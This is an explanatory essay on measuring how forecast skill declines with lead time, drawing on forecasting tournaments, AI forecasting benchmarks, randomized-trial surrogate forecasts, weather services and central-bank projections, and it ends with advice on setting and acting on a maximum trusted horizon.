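The most direct way to test long-range forecasting is to score forecasts that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and found that he could learn little from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Others are precise, but there are no reliable data to check them against. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The two sources that could confirm this gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

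Even a forecast that anyone can check may reveal little about skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time could have been 90 percent sure every time or have claimed only even odds. They also seldom left a benchmark, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people from the same date. For example, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 was about 10 too high, but it looks better beside a straight line through the previous ten years, which would have been about 17 too low.

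Muehlhauser also found that most forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their work. Few studies could show whether a better result came from the method or from the people who used it. It was unclear whether lessons from old forecasts applied to the kind Open Philanthropy makes, which are often quick and imprecise. The organization paid for a new study of old forecasts, but it treated each forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

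Muehlhauser also checked a claim that skeptics often repeat from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". In the published scores, he found a smaller difference than he had assumed between forecasts one to two years ahead and those mostly three to five years ahead. The same research by Tetlock produced the nuclear and border forecasts with lead times of up to 25 years, which avoid more of the problems Muehlhauser describes than most other long-range forecasts do.

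### The Good Judgment Project's accuracy curve

Tournaments avoid most of these problems, because the organizers write precise questions, collect probabilities and score everyone on the same outcomes. The best-known entrant is the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the project called the most accurate of them *superforecasters*. Most forecasts had lead times of one to six months.

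Muehlhauser published a curve from one of the project's internal reports. It plots accuracy against the number of days before each question closed:

- About 375 days before the close, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better.
- Superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before the close as 125 days before it.
- Immediately before the close, both groups were almost always right.

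Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" as lead time increases, but he accepted that nobody can tell from the data whether it does.

The curve uses the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gave 60 and 30 percent to two events that happened, and 40 and 10 percent to two that did not. The event that happened has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

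The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it is related to resolution and ignores calibration. A forecaster who gives 15 percent to every event that happens and 5 percent to every event that does not has a perfect AUC, even though most events given 15 percent should not happen if the forecasts are calibrated. The curve therefore cannot show whether the superforecasters' probabilities could be taken literally a year ahead.

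The flat stretch between 125 and 375 days is also weak evidence. Most forecasts had lead times of six months or less, so relatively few can have contributed to the far end of the curve. If the questions open for more than a year were easier than the rest, the curve could be flat even if accuracy on every question fell with lead time.

### Questions with a deadline

Accuracy also rises before a question closes, partly because many tournament questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. As that date approaches, less time remains for the event to happen and forecasters learn what has happened so far, so the question gets easier even if nobody gets better at forecasting.

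Suppose a ceasefire has a 0.2 percent chance of collapsing on any day, and forecasters who know only this daily chance are asked whether it will collapse within 365 days. The best forecast on the first day is 1 − 0.998^365, or 52 percent. If the ceasefire has held until 30 days before the deadline, the best forecast is 1 − 0.998^30, or 6 percent. If it has already collapsed, the best forecast is 100 percent.

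| Days left | Chance that it has already collapsed | Best forecast if it has not | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0% | 52% | 0.25 |
| 180 | 31% | 30% | 0.15 |
| 90 | 42% | 16% | 0.08 |
| 30 | 49% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 51% | 1% | 0.01 |

The forecaster knows the same thing about the future in every row, but a reader could conclude from the scores that forecasts are worthless a year ahead and nearly perfect a week ahead.

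The results can be even more misleading if a question closes as soon as the event happens and researchers count back from that day. If the ceasefire held all year, the forecast made 30 days before the close gave a 6 percent chance of collapse. If it collapsed on day 200, the forecast made 30 days before the close came from day 170, when 195 days of the year remained, and gave a 32 percent chance. Any ceasefire that collapsed before the last day has a higher forecast than any that held, so the AUC is almost exactly 1. The forecasters could not have used this pattern, because they did not know when the question would close.

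Organizers can avoid both problems by asking about a fixed period, such as whether the ceasefire will collapse in June 2028, and repeating the question on several dates beforehand. Neither problem explains why superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters at 375 days, provided both groups answered the same questions. That gap is reasonable evidence of skill about a year ahead, but the shape of the curve is weak evidence of how skill changes at longer lead times.

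### When long-range questions are easier

Public forecasting websites have some forecasts with longer lead times. On PredictionBook, hobbyists record probabilities for questions that they mostly write themselves. The forecasts made furthest ahead had the best average scores:

| Lead time | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
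| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

When forecasts five years ahead score better than forecasts five months ahead, it is more likely because people ask different questions about the distant future than because they see it more clearly. Suppose that, as lead time increases, the Brier score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 on easy questions and from 0.20 to 0.25 on hard ones. If easy questions make up 20 percent of short-range forecasts and 80 percent of long-range ones, the average score falls from 0.17 to 0.13. The overall average improves even though forecasts on both kinds of question get worse, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

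The reversal does not appear everywhere. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for writing and settling questions, the community's combined forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.15 at lead times under a year and 0.17 at longer ones. In a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, David Bernard cites Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants, which were about equally accurate at short and long lead times. One suggested reason is that staff avoid long-range forecasts about things that look too hard to predict.

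Comparing forecasts of different questions can hide a real decline in accuracy with lead time, because some questions are harder than others. Comparing forecasts of the same question at different dates removes this problem. On both websites, later forecasts of the same question were generally more accurate, although on PredictionBook this was clear only after excluding questions with fewer than ten forecasts. But this comparison can exaggerate the decline, because it brings back the problem of the shrinking period.

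Forecasters on both websites also expected events to happen more often than they did, especially in forecasts more than a year ahead. A correction fitted to half of the more active PredictionBook users' forecasts lowers a 50 percent forecast to 45 percent at lead times under a year, and to 32 percent at more than five years. The corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated on the other half, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But overestimation that grows with lead time is plausible, because most questions were about whether something would change, and people may be reluctant to give a very low probability to a change that sounds possible and has years to happen.

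### Forecasts of long-run effects in randomized trials

Bernard forecast each outcome at several lead times to control for differences between questions. He used eight randomized trials of aid programs, including cash transfers in Colombia, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. He always forecast a program's long-run effect, the difference in an outcome such as income between people who received the program and people who did not.

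His statistical method, the surrogate index, involves no human judgment. A researcher uses data on other people, whose later outcomes are already known, to fit a model that predicts those outcomes from earlier ones. The researcher then applies the model to the early results of everyone in the trial. The forecast effect is the difference between the two groups' predicted outcomes. A forecast of the effect in year 10 has a lead time of eight years if it uses surveys from year 2, and four years if it uses surveys from year 6.

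Bernard measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome among people who did not receive the program. On average, the forecasts were 0.047 standard deviations too low, and he corrected them for this. When he compared forecasts of the same outcome, the mean squared error grew by only 0.0009 for each year of lead time. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. When he also compared forecasts across different outcomes, the estimated growth was 0.0026 a year, nearly three times as fast.

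To judge how much a forecast is still worth after many years, Bernard compared this error with the variance of the actual long-run effects, which was 0.054. If someone expects no effect before seeing the forecast, and all errors follow a bell curve, the share of the forecast effect that they should believe is

weight = variance of effects ÷ (variance of effects + error variance).

At the central estimate, the error variance after 20 years is 0.018 and the weight is 0.75. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the weight is 0.47. Bernard also extrapolated far beyond the data. The weight falls to 0.10 after 561 years if error grows steadily, after 68 years if it grows faster, and after 13,276 years if it grows more slowly, so 20 years of data are evidently not enough to determine what happens over centuries.

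The 20-year result is fragile. Only the deworming trial lasted that long, and the next longest lasted 12 years, so all the evidence beyond 12 years comes from one program in one country. Bernard warns that researchers may follow up mainly the trials in which they expect lasting effects, which could make long-run effects look more predictable than they are. His estimate also assumes zero error at zero lead time.

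A trial is also unusually favorable for long-range forecasting because both groups live through the same recessions, elections and epidemics, so much of their effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's outcomes from the other's. Shifts in an average are the main reason economic forecasts fail badly, and the subtraction removes any shift that affects both groups equally. The slow growth in error that Bernard found is therefore encouraging for estimates of a deworming program's effect, but gives little reason to trust long-range forecasts of Kenya's average income.

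### AI forecasters on short questions

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can forecast far more questions than people can. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test that compares these models with superforecasters and the public. Every two weeks, AI developers receive 1,000 questions about future events. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in a country or the price of a share.

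For each data question, forecasters give probabilities for eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. The same questions appear at every lead time, so a change in the mix of questions cannot hide a decline in accuracy. This design should eventually give one of the best available measurements of how accuracy changes with lead time.

In 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI model, but newer results have replaced that finding. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reports a later round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending this trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December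 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

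Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters and the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for question difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

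Scores on market questions have another weakness, because entrants receive the current market price with each question (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). By August 11, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system could therefore score well just by copying the price, so similar scores on these questions are only weak evidence of similar judgment.

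Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems with old human scores by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

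*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but the rankings are public. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems now match skilled people on the short-term questions usual in tournaments.

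### Longer lead times and leaked answers

We don't yet know whether AI also matches skilled people at forecasting several years ahead, mainly because the outcomes are not in. A system enters ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after its first forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day data questions have come due. Systems enter the preliminary ranking, where 17 submissions were ahead of superforecasters in July, after about ten days. Three-year forecasts made in 2024 come due in 2027, but for the systems that caught up with superforecasters in 2026, the three-year results will arrive in 2029 and the ten-year results in 2036.

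The strengths of AI systems could matter less in forecasts that look ten years ahead. An AI system can read hundreds of news articles in a few minutes to build a detailed picture of the present, but for many subjects the present is a poor guide to the next decade. In economics, richer models made forecasts more accurate within the content horizon without extending it much, and the same could happen with AI. But AI systems are also good at looking up data and working out base rates, which are useful at any lead time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats how far AI's success on traditional questions carries over to other kinds as an open question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that calibration on clear questions may not extend to distant and loosely defined ones, such as when AI will match human abilities in general.

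Hindcasts would give a quicker answer, but they are hard to do fairly with a language model. If a researcher asks a model in 2026 to forecast the economy of 2020 as if it were 2010, its training data already contain the outcome. Even a small leak makes a large difference. If leaked answers had let the model that scored 0.101 answer a fifth of the questions perfectly, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score would have fallen to 0.081, the same as the superforecasters' score.

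Telling a model to forget later events does not solve the problem, because the model still does not behave as if it were truly ignorant of them, according to research by Li and colleagues cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). It is safer to use only questions settled after a model's training data end, but Karger and colleagues warn that developers' stated end dates can be wrong and that later stages of training can add newer information. For these reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that reported superhuman accuracy on questions that had already been settled.

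The ForecastBench and Metaculus results don't have this problem, because nobody knew the outcomes when the systems made their forecasts. A fair test of ten-year forecasts requires either using a model trained only on text more than ten years old or waiting ten years for the outcomes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about both the next few years and the decades up to 2100. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

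Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability they assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
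| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models was behind all four outcomes, so they are not independent tests, but the pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

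On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

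Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend, much like the social scientists who forecast social trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

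The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a strong relationship would probably have shown up, but a weak one could easily have gone undetected, especially since 38 questions measure a person's accuracy imprecisely.

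On AI questions alone, subject experts gave the progress that actually occurred about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. They also gave a 9 percent chance, compared with the superforecasters' 1 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' better record on benchmarks is a reason to give their views on the pace of AI more weight, at least for the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, because catastrophe also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond.

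For rare disasters, a short record can favor the less accurate forecaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. One forecaster knows this, and another believes the chance is 0.1 percent. Over three years, they forecast 3 and 0.3 percent. There is a 97 percent chance that nothing happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the first forecaster would put the chance of a catastrophe at 54 percent and the second at 8 percent.

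## Choosing how far ahead to issue and trust a forecast

Forecasters have to decide now whether to publish a forecast for 2045, and planners have to decide whether to rely on it, though nobody can score it for almost twenty years. A statistics office publishes for thousands of users whose decisions it doesn't know, so it should forecast only as far ahead as it can show skill. But some of those users should rely on its forecasts only at much shorter lead times, because only a confident forecast would change their plans.

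### Setting a maximum lead time

A forecaster can set the limit in six steps:

1. Define the target exactly. "Inflation in 2030" could mean the average for the year or the rate in December, and the two can have different content horizons. Agencies revise GDP figures for years, so the definition should also say which release will settle the forecast.
2. Choose the benchmark before seeing any results, and calculate it only from data available on each forecast date. If several simple benchmarks are plausible, use the one that is hardest to beat.
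3. Make hindcasts at every lead time. Galbraith and Tkacz point out that starting them later in the record improves the early estimates but leaves fewer forecasts to score.
4. Plot skill against lead time, with a confidence interval that allows for overlapping forecasts.
5. Set the minimum skill that would make a forecast useful. Catt suggests considering what it costs to build and maintain a model, what errors cost, and how much is at stake in the decision, but prescribes no formula.
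6. Beyond the last lead time that passes, publish the benchmark or a wide range, and tell readers that this is what they are getting.

Suppose 40 years of hindcasts give the following invented results, and a forecast needs a skill of at least 0.10 to be useful.

| Lead time in years | Estimated skill | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.69 |
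| 3 | 0.26 | −0.08 to 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.11 | −0.23 to 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −0.21 to 0.27 |

The skill estimate stays above 0.10 for five years, but the lower end of its interval stays above 0.10 for only two. A forecaster who wants to be fairly sure of being useful should stop at two years. Publishing the three-year and five-year forecasts is also defensible if the forecaster marks them as unproven, since the data are compatible with considerable skill.

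Breitung and Knüppel test for skill at each lead time in turn, starting with the shortest. They stop at the first lead time where they cannot detect skill and take the one before it as the limit. With a 5 percent significance level, the chance of finding the true limit approaches 95 percent as the number of forecasts grows. With short records, the procedure usually stops too early. It can also miss skill that returns at a longer lead time, as in seasonal series.

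A forecaster can move the published forecast gradually toward the benchmark as lead time grows, rather than switching to it abruptly at the limit. Suppose the benchmark is average growth of 2 percent and, at a three-year lead time, forecasts one percentage point above average have typically preceded growth only 0.3 points above average. If the model predicts 3 percent, the forecaster should publish 2.3 percent. At longer lead times the 0.3 shrinks toward zero, so the published forecast approaches 2 percent.

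### How much skill a decision needs

How much skill a forecast needs to be useful depends on what users can do with it, as a version of Richardson's cost-loss model shows. Suppose strikes close a port in 20 percent of years. Each closure costs an importer 100 units unless the importer has stockpiled beforehand, which costs 40. Without a forecast, the importer should never stockpile, because 40 is more than the expected annual loss of 20.

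A forecast made shortly before the year begins gives a closure an 80 percent chance in a fifth of years and a 5 percent chance in the rest. A forecast made much earlier gives 35 percent in a fifth of years and 16.25 percent in the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated and average 20 percent. The later forecast has a Brier skill score of 0.56 relative to the base rate, and the earlier one has a score of about 0.035.

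| Forecast | Cost of protection | Best policy | Average yearly cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Never protect | 20 | 0 |
| Near | 40 | Protect when the forecast is 80% | 12 | 8 |
| Distant | 40 | Never protect | 20 | 0 |
| Distant | 30 | Protect when the forecast is 35% | 19 | 1 |

With the near forecast, the importer pays 40 in one year out of five, an average of 8 a year, and loses an average of 4 a year to closures in the other years. The distant forecast has skill, but it does not change the importer's decision when protection costs 40, because its highest probability is 35 percent. If protection costs 30 when arranged early, the same forecast saves the importer 1 unit a year.

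That saving disappears if the importer can wait for the near forecast. Suppose the near forecast includes all the information in the distant one. In years when the distant forecast is 35 percent, the near forecast will be 80 percent two times in five. Waiting in those years costs 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 19 on average, which is less than 30. Early protection would have to cost less than 19 to be worth buying. Distant forecasts are therefore most valuable when acting early is much cheaper than acting late, or when acting late is impossible, as with a power station that takes ten years to build.

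The example also gives a minimum skill for the fifth step. A calibrated forecast that singles out a fifth of years has to raise the probability above 40 percent in those years to affect the decision of an importer whose protection costs 40, which requires a skill of more than 0.06. For an importer who pays 30, a skill of about 0.016 is enough. A publisher with many kinds of users can't choose one threshold that suits them all, which is a good reason to publish the skill at each lead time along with the forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) likewise hosts guidance that the value of seasonal forecasts has to be judged case by case, by their effect on the user's decision.

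### When there are too few past cases

Hindcasts soon become inadequate as lead times grow. A researcher needs about 24 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a skill of 0.25 with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and about 61 to detect a skill of 0.10. Twenty-four ten-year periods that don't overlap would take 240 years, and few social records are that long.

Forecasters can pool similar cases, such as many countries or technologies, but this helps less when the cases share shocks. If the results for any two countries are correlated at 0.3, twenty countries provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Forecasters also have to choose the cases without looking at how they turned out. Farmer and Lafond did not do this when they chose technologies.

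Another option is to test the parts of a forecast separately. A demographer who can't test a thirty-year population forecast can still check how well earlier forecasts predicted deaths, births and migration over ten years. Good results for deaths and poor ones for migration would support a forecast of the number of pensioners much more than a forecast of total population. But ten-year checks don't show how errors in the parts combine over thirty years.

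Forecasters can also use the error formulas to estimate a limit when they cannot test forecasts directly. Since errors in the estimated drift dominate once the lead time is longer than the record, a forecaster with 30 years of data should be very reluctant to publish a single number for 40 years ahead. The calculation is worth repeating with pessimistic assumptions about shocks and breaks, because a short record may not include them.

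If there is still too little evidence, the forecaster should publish the benchmark with a wide range and describe longer forecasts as untested, not as having no skill. Archiving the untested forecasts with their dates, probabilities and benchmarks takes little effort and would spare later researchers the problems Open Philanthropy had with old forecasts.

### How weather services match forecasts to skill

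Weather services reduce the detail in their forecasts as lead time grows. ECMWF issues these products:

| Lead time | Main content |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 days | Detailed forecasts and probabilities of weather events |
| Up to 46 days | Differences from normal, averaged over calendar weeks |
| Up to 7 months | Differences from normal, mostly averaged over three months, and probabilities of above-normal, normal and below-normal conditions |
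| Up to 13 months, four times a year | An extension of the seasonal forecasts |

The weekly averages in ECMWF's forecasts avoid what an older edition of its guide, *Extended Range Output*, called "unsupportable detail on individual days". According to its *Fact sheet* on these forecasts, the averaging period grows with lead time, and longer-term predictions are possible because the ocean, ice and parts of the land change more slowly than the air.

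Averaging over more days raises skill because daily variation partly cancels. Suppose a warm or cold ocean shifts a whole season's temperature by an amount that forecasters know in advance and that has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Daily weather adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Skill is then 1/(1 + 16), or 0.06, for a single day, 0.30 for a weekly average and 0.85 for a 90-day average. Real skill rises much less, because warm and cold days come in runs and forecasters don't know the ocean's effect exactly.

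Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, measured this with a year of ECMWF forecasts. They defined the limit as the lead time at which the forecasts stopped being significantly better than the past distribution of weather for the time of year, using a strict 99 percent criterion. For temperatures roughly 1.5 kilometers above the ground, the limits in days were:

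| Averaging period | Northern hemisphere | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 23 | 16.5 |
| 2 days | 25 | 18 |
| 8 days | More than 28 | 25 |

The limit is much longer for some variables, such as monthly average sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops. Forecasts of it have skill up to a year ahead. But Buizza and colleagues concede that skill near the limit is so small that very few users may be able to exploit it. With a large sample, a significance test can detect skill too slight to change any decision, so a forecast can pass the test without being useful.

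For routine monitoring, ECMWF uses higher thresholds. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, track the lead time at which the skill of rainfall probabilities falls below 10 percent, which is about seven days. ECMWF chose this threshold to measure progress around that lead time, so it is a poor guide to what any particular user needs. Haiden and colleagues also use hindcasts covering the past 20 years to see whether forecasts three weeks ahead are improving, because live forecast results vary too much from year to year.

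ECMWF publishes seasonal forecasts even for some places where they have little or no skill. In *Seasonal Forecasts*, it warns that skill is "vanishingly small" in some regions for some variables, and advises users to study past results before relying on the charts. Seasonal skill is low or undetectable over most of Europe. One reason to issue such forecasts anyway is demand, for example from renewable energy producers. Another is that difficult forecasts reveal weaknesses in the models, and correcting these can improve forecasts at every lead time.

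The US Climate Prediction Center marks the areas where its seasonal forecast switches to the benchmark. Its *seasonal Outlook* divides outcomes into above normal, near normal and below normal. Where the forecasters have no reason to favor above or below normal, they give each category a 33.3 percent chance and mark the area "EC", for equal chances. In August 2025, the Center gave parts of the Southwest a 60 to 70 percent chance of above-normal temperatures for the coming season and marked the Northern Plains as EC (Climate Prediction Center, 2025). Economic forecasters could likewise label each figure that is only a long-run average.

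How far ahead a forecast can be trusted also depends on the situation. ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts* notes that forecasts are typically more reliable when they start during an active Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain and wind that influences weather elsewhere for weeks. Bach and colleagues treat the limit as varying from forecast to forecast. In their model of error growth, most forecasts pass a given error threshold at around the same time, but some stay below it for much longer. A fixed maximum lead time is therefore too long for some forecasts and too short for others.

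Better methods also extend how far ahead forecasts can be trusted, though often not by much. By 2025 the leading AI weather models were about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model on a standard measure of large-scale flow. ECMWF plans to look further ahead for slower variables. *Implementation of SEAS6* (Stockdale, 2026) lists a two-year El Niño outlook among the features of the center's next seasonal system, which has no confirmed launch date.

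### Why social forecasters can't simply copy them

Social forecasters have far fewer independent cases to test their models on than weather forecasters, who can test theirs every day under physical laws that don't change. The social relationships they model may also change before they have collected enough cases. A content horizon measured during a calm decade can therefore be badly wrong in the next, as the Bank of England's inflation errors after 2021 suggest.

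Weather services can also produce hindcasts by running today's model on the weather of the past twenty years, without giving it data on what happened next. An economist who tries to repeat a judgment from 2006 already knows about the 2008 financial crisis. Hindcasts therefore work for fixed statistical rules but poorly for expert judgment, so experts have to build up a record in real time.

Unlike the weather, people and governments react to forecasts. Weather services, like social forecasters, have a moving benchmark, because the average of past decades becomes a worse guide to what is normal as the climate warms. But that warming is much more gradual than many breaks in social data series.

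Reducing detail with lead time still carries over well to social forecasts. An economic forecaster could publish quarterly growth for the next two quarters, average growth for the two years after that, and then a long-run range. But averaging doesn't guarantee skill. If a series has no slow component that forecasters can predict, averaging reduces the forecast's error and the benchmark's error equally.

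### Why central banks look further ahead

Central banks have instead begun forecasting further ahead. Since 2009, Federal Reserve officials have published projections for the longer run as well as the next few years. Breitung and Knüppel note that the Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) both lengthened their forecasts although it was unclear whether the additional years contained useful information. In *The limits of the ECB's inflation forecasts*, Conrad and Enders (2024) argue that the ECB's inflation forecasts are uninformative more than one year ahead.

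Longer forecasts can be useful even when they are no more accurate than a benchmark. The main argument for them is that monetary policy works slowly. A change in interest rates may take a year or two to have most of its effect on prices, so a central bank that looks only two quarters ahead can't explain what its decision is meant to achieve. Longer projections also make the bank's staff check that their assumptions about wages, spending and interest rates are consistent, and they give finance ministries and pension funds a common set of figures for planning.

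Central banks also use long projections to communicate their intentions. If inflation is 5 percent and a central bank projects 2 percent in three years, it tells the public that it intends to bring inflation back to its target and roughly how fast. If this persuades firms to raise prices less, the projection helps to bring inflation down.

Low skill can result from good policy. Suppose a central bank foresees that inflation will be 4 percent in two years unless it acts, and it raises interest rates just enough to bring inflation to 2 percent. If it always does this, its two-year forecast will always be 2 percent and will have no skill against a benchmark that always predicts 2 percent. The bank's foresight is valuable because it guides the interest rate, but the forecast doesn't show it.

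This defense doesn't justify basing policy on a distant forecast. Critics said the European Central Bank acted too late because its forecasts underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022. A central bank that expects inflation to return to target by itself has little reason to raise interest rates, so a mistaken forecast can delay its response for months. Conrad, Enders and Müller conclude that central banks stabilize inflation best by targeting current inflation.

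A bank has good reason to publish the longer figures, provided it separates what it predicts from what it assumes or intends. The Fed partly does this by listing its longer-run figures separately. A bank could also print its past forecast skill at each lead time next to the figures, and show what it would expect if interest rates stayed unchanged. Readers could then use the longer figures for planning without mistaking them for evidence about a particular year.

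### Acting on a short trusted horizon

A planner may have to make a decision that lasts thirty years when forecasts are useful for only two. The planner can often change the decision so that it depends less on distant forecasts.

Frequent updating is the simplest way to keep lead times short. If a stationary series keeps 80 percent of its deviation from the average each year, a single forecast of the next five years has an average skill of 0.32, while a new one-year forecast made every year has a skill of 0.64. The gain is useful only if a planner can still change course when the new forecast arrives.

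Users lose confidence in forecasts that swing back and forth between updates. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* advises forecasters to avoid sudden reversals where possible, and ECMWF measures how much its successive forecasts for the same date differ. But a forecaster who holds back new information to look consistent makes the forecast worse. It is better to publish small revisions often and explain what caused them.

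*Staged decisions* divide a large commitment into smaller ones. For example, the importer might be able to reserve warehouse space early for 5 units, reducing the later cost of protection from 40 to 20. In years when the distant forecast is 35 percent, reserving the space and then waiting for the near forecast costs an average of 5 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 16 units, compared with 19 for waiting without it. In the other years, reserving would raise the average cost from 10.25 to 12.25. The distant forecast is too weak to justify full protection, but the importer can use it to decide when to reserve space.

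The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defenses uses this approach over several decades. The plan sets out alternative sequences of improvements, and Britain's Environment Agency monitors sea level and other indicators to decide when to make the next improvement. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring the work forward. Staging isn't always possible, since some projects, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished. Keeping options open also costs money. A city that reserves land for a future reservoir, for example, can't build homes there.

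Planners can also forecast a total or an average instead of a date. If a recession has a 12 percent chance of starting in any year, nobody can say which year one will start, but the chance that at least one will start within ten years is 72 percent. A government can build up reserves on that basis without knowing when it will need them.

Early indicators help when a cause comes well before its effect, as births do for school enrollment. They are less reliable for rare events. Suppose a warning sign appears before 80 percent of financial crises but also in 10 percent of calm years, and crises occur in 5 percent of years. Only about 30 percent of warnings will precede a crisis. A warning still raises the probability of a crisis sixfold, which can justify inexpensive precautions such as closer inspection of banks. Planners should decide in advance what level of the indicator will trigger which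 action, because unwelcome warnings are easy to explain away.

### Scenarios and plans that work in many futures

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. Organizations test their plans against several scenarios. The *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting in unstable economies, reports that some major central banks are replacing fan charts, which show ranges around a central forecast, with a set of scenarios with none designated as the central projection.

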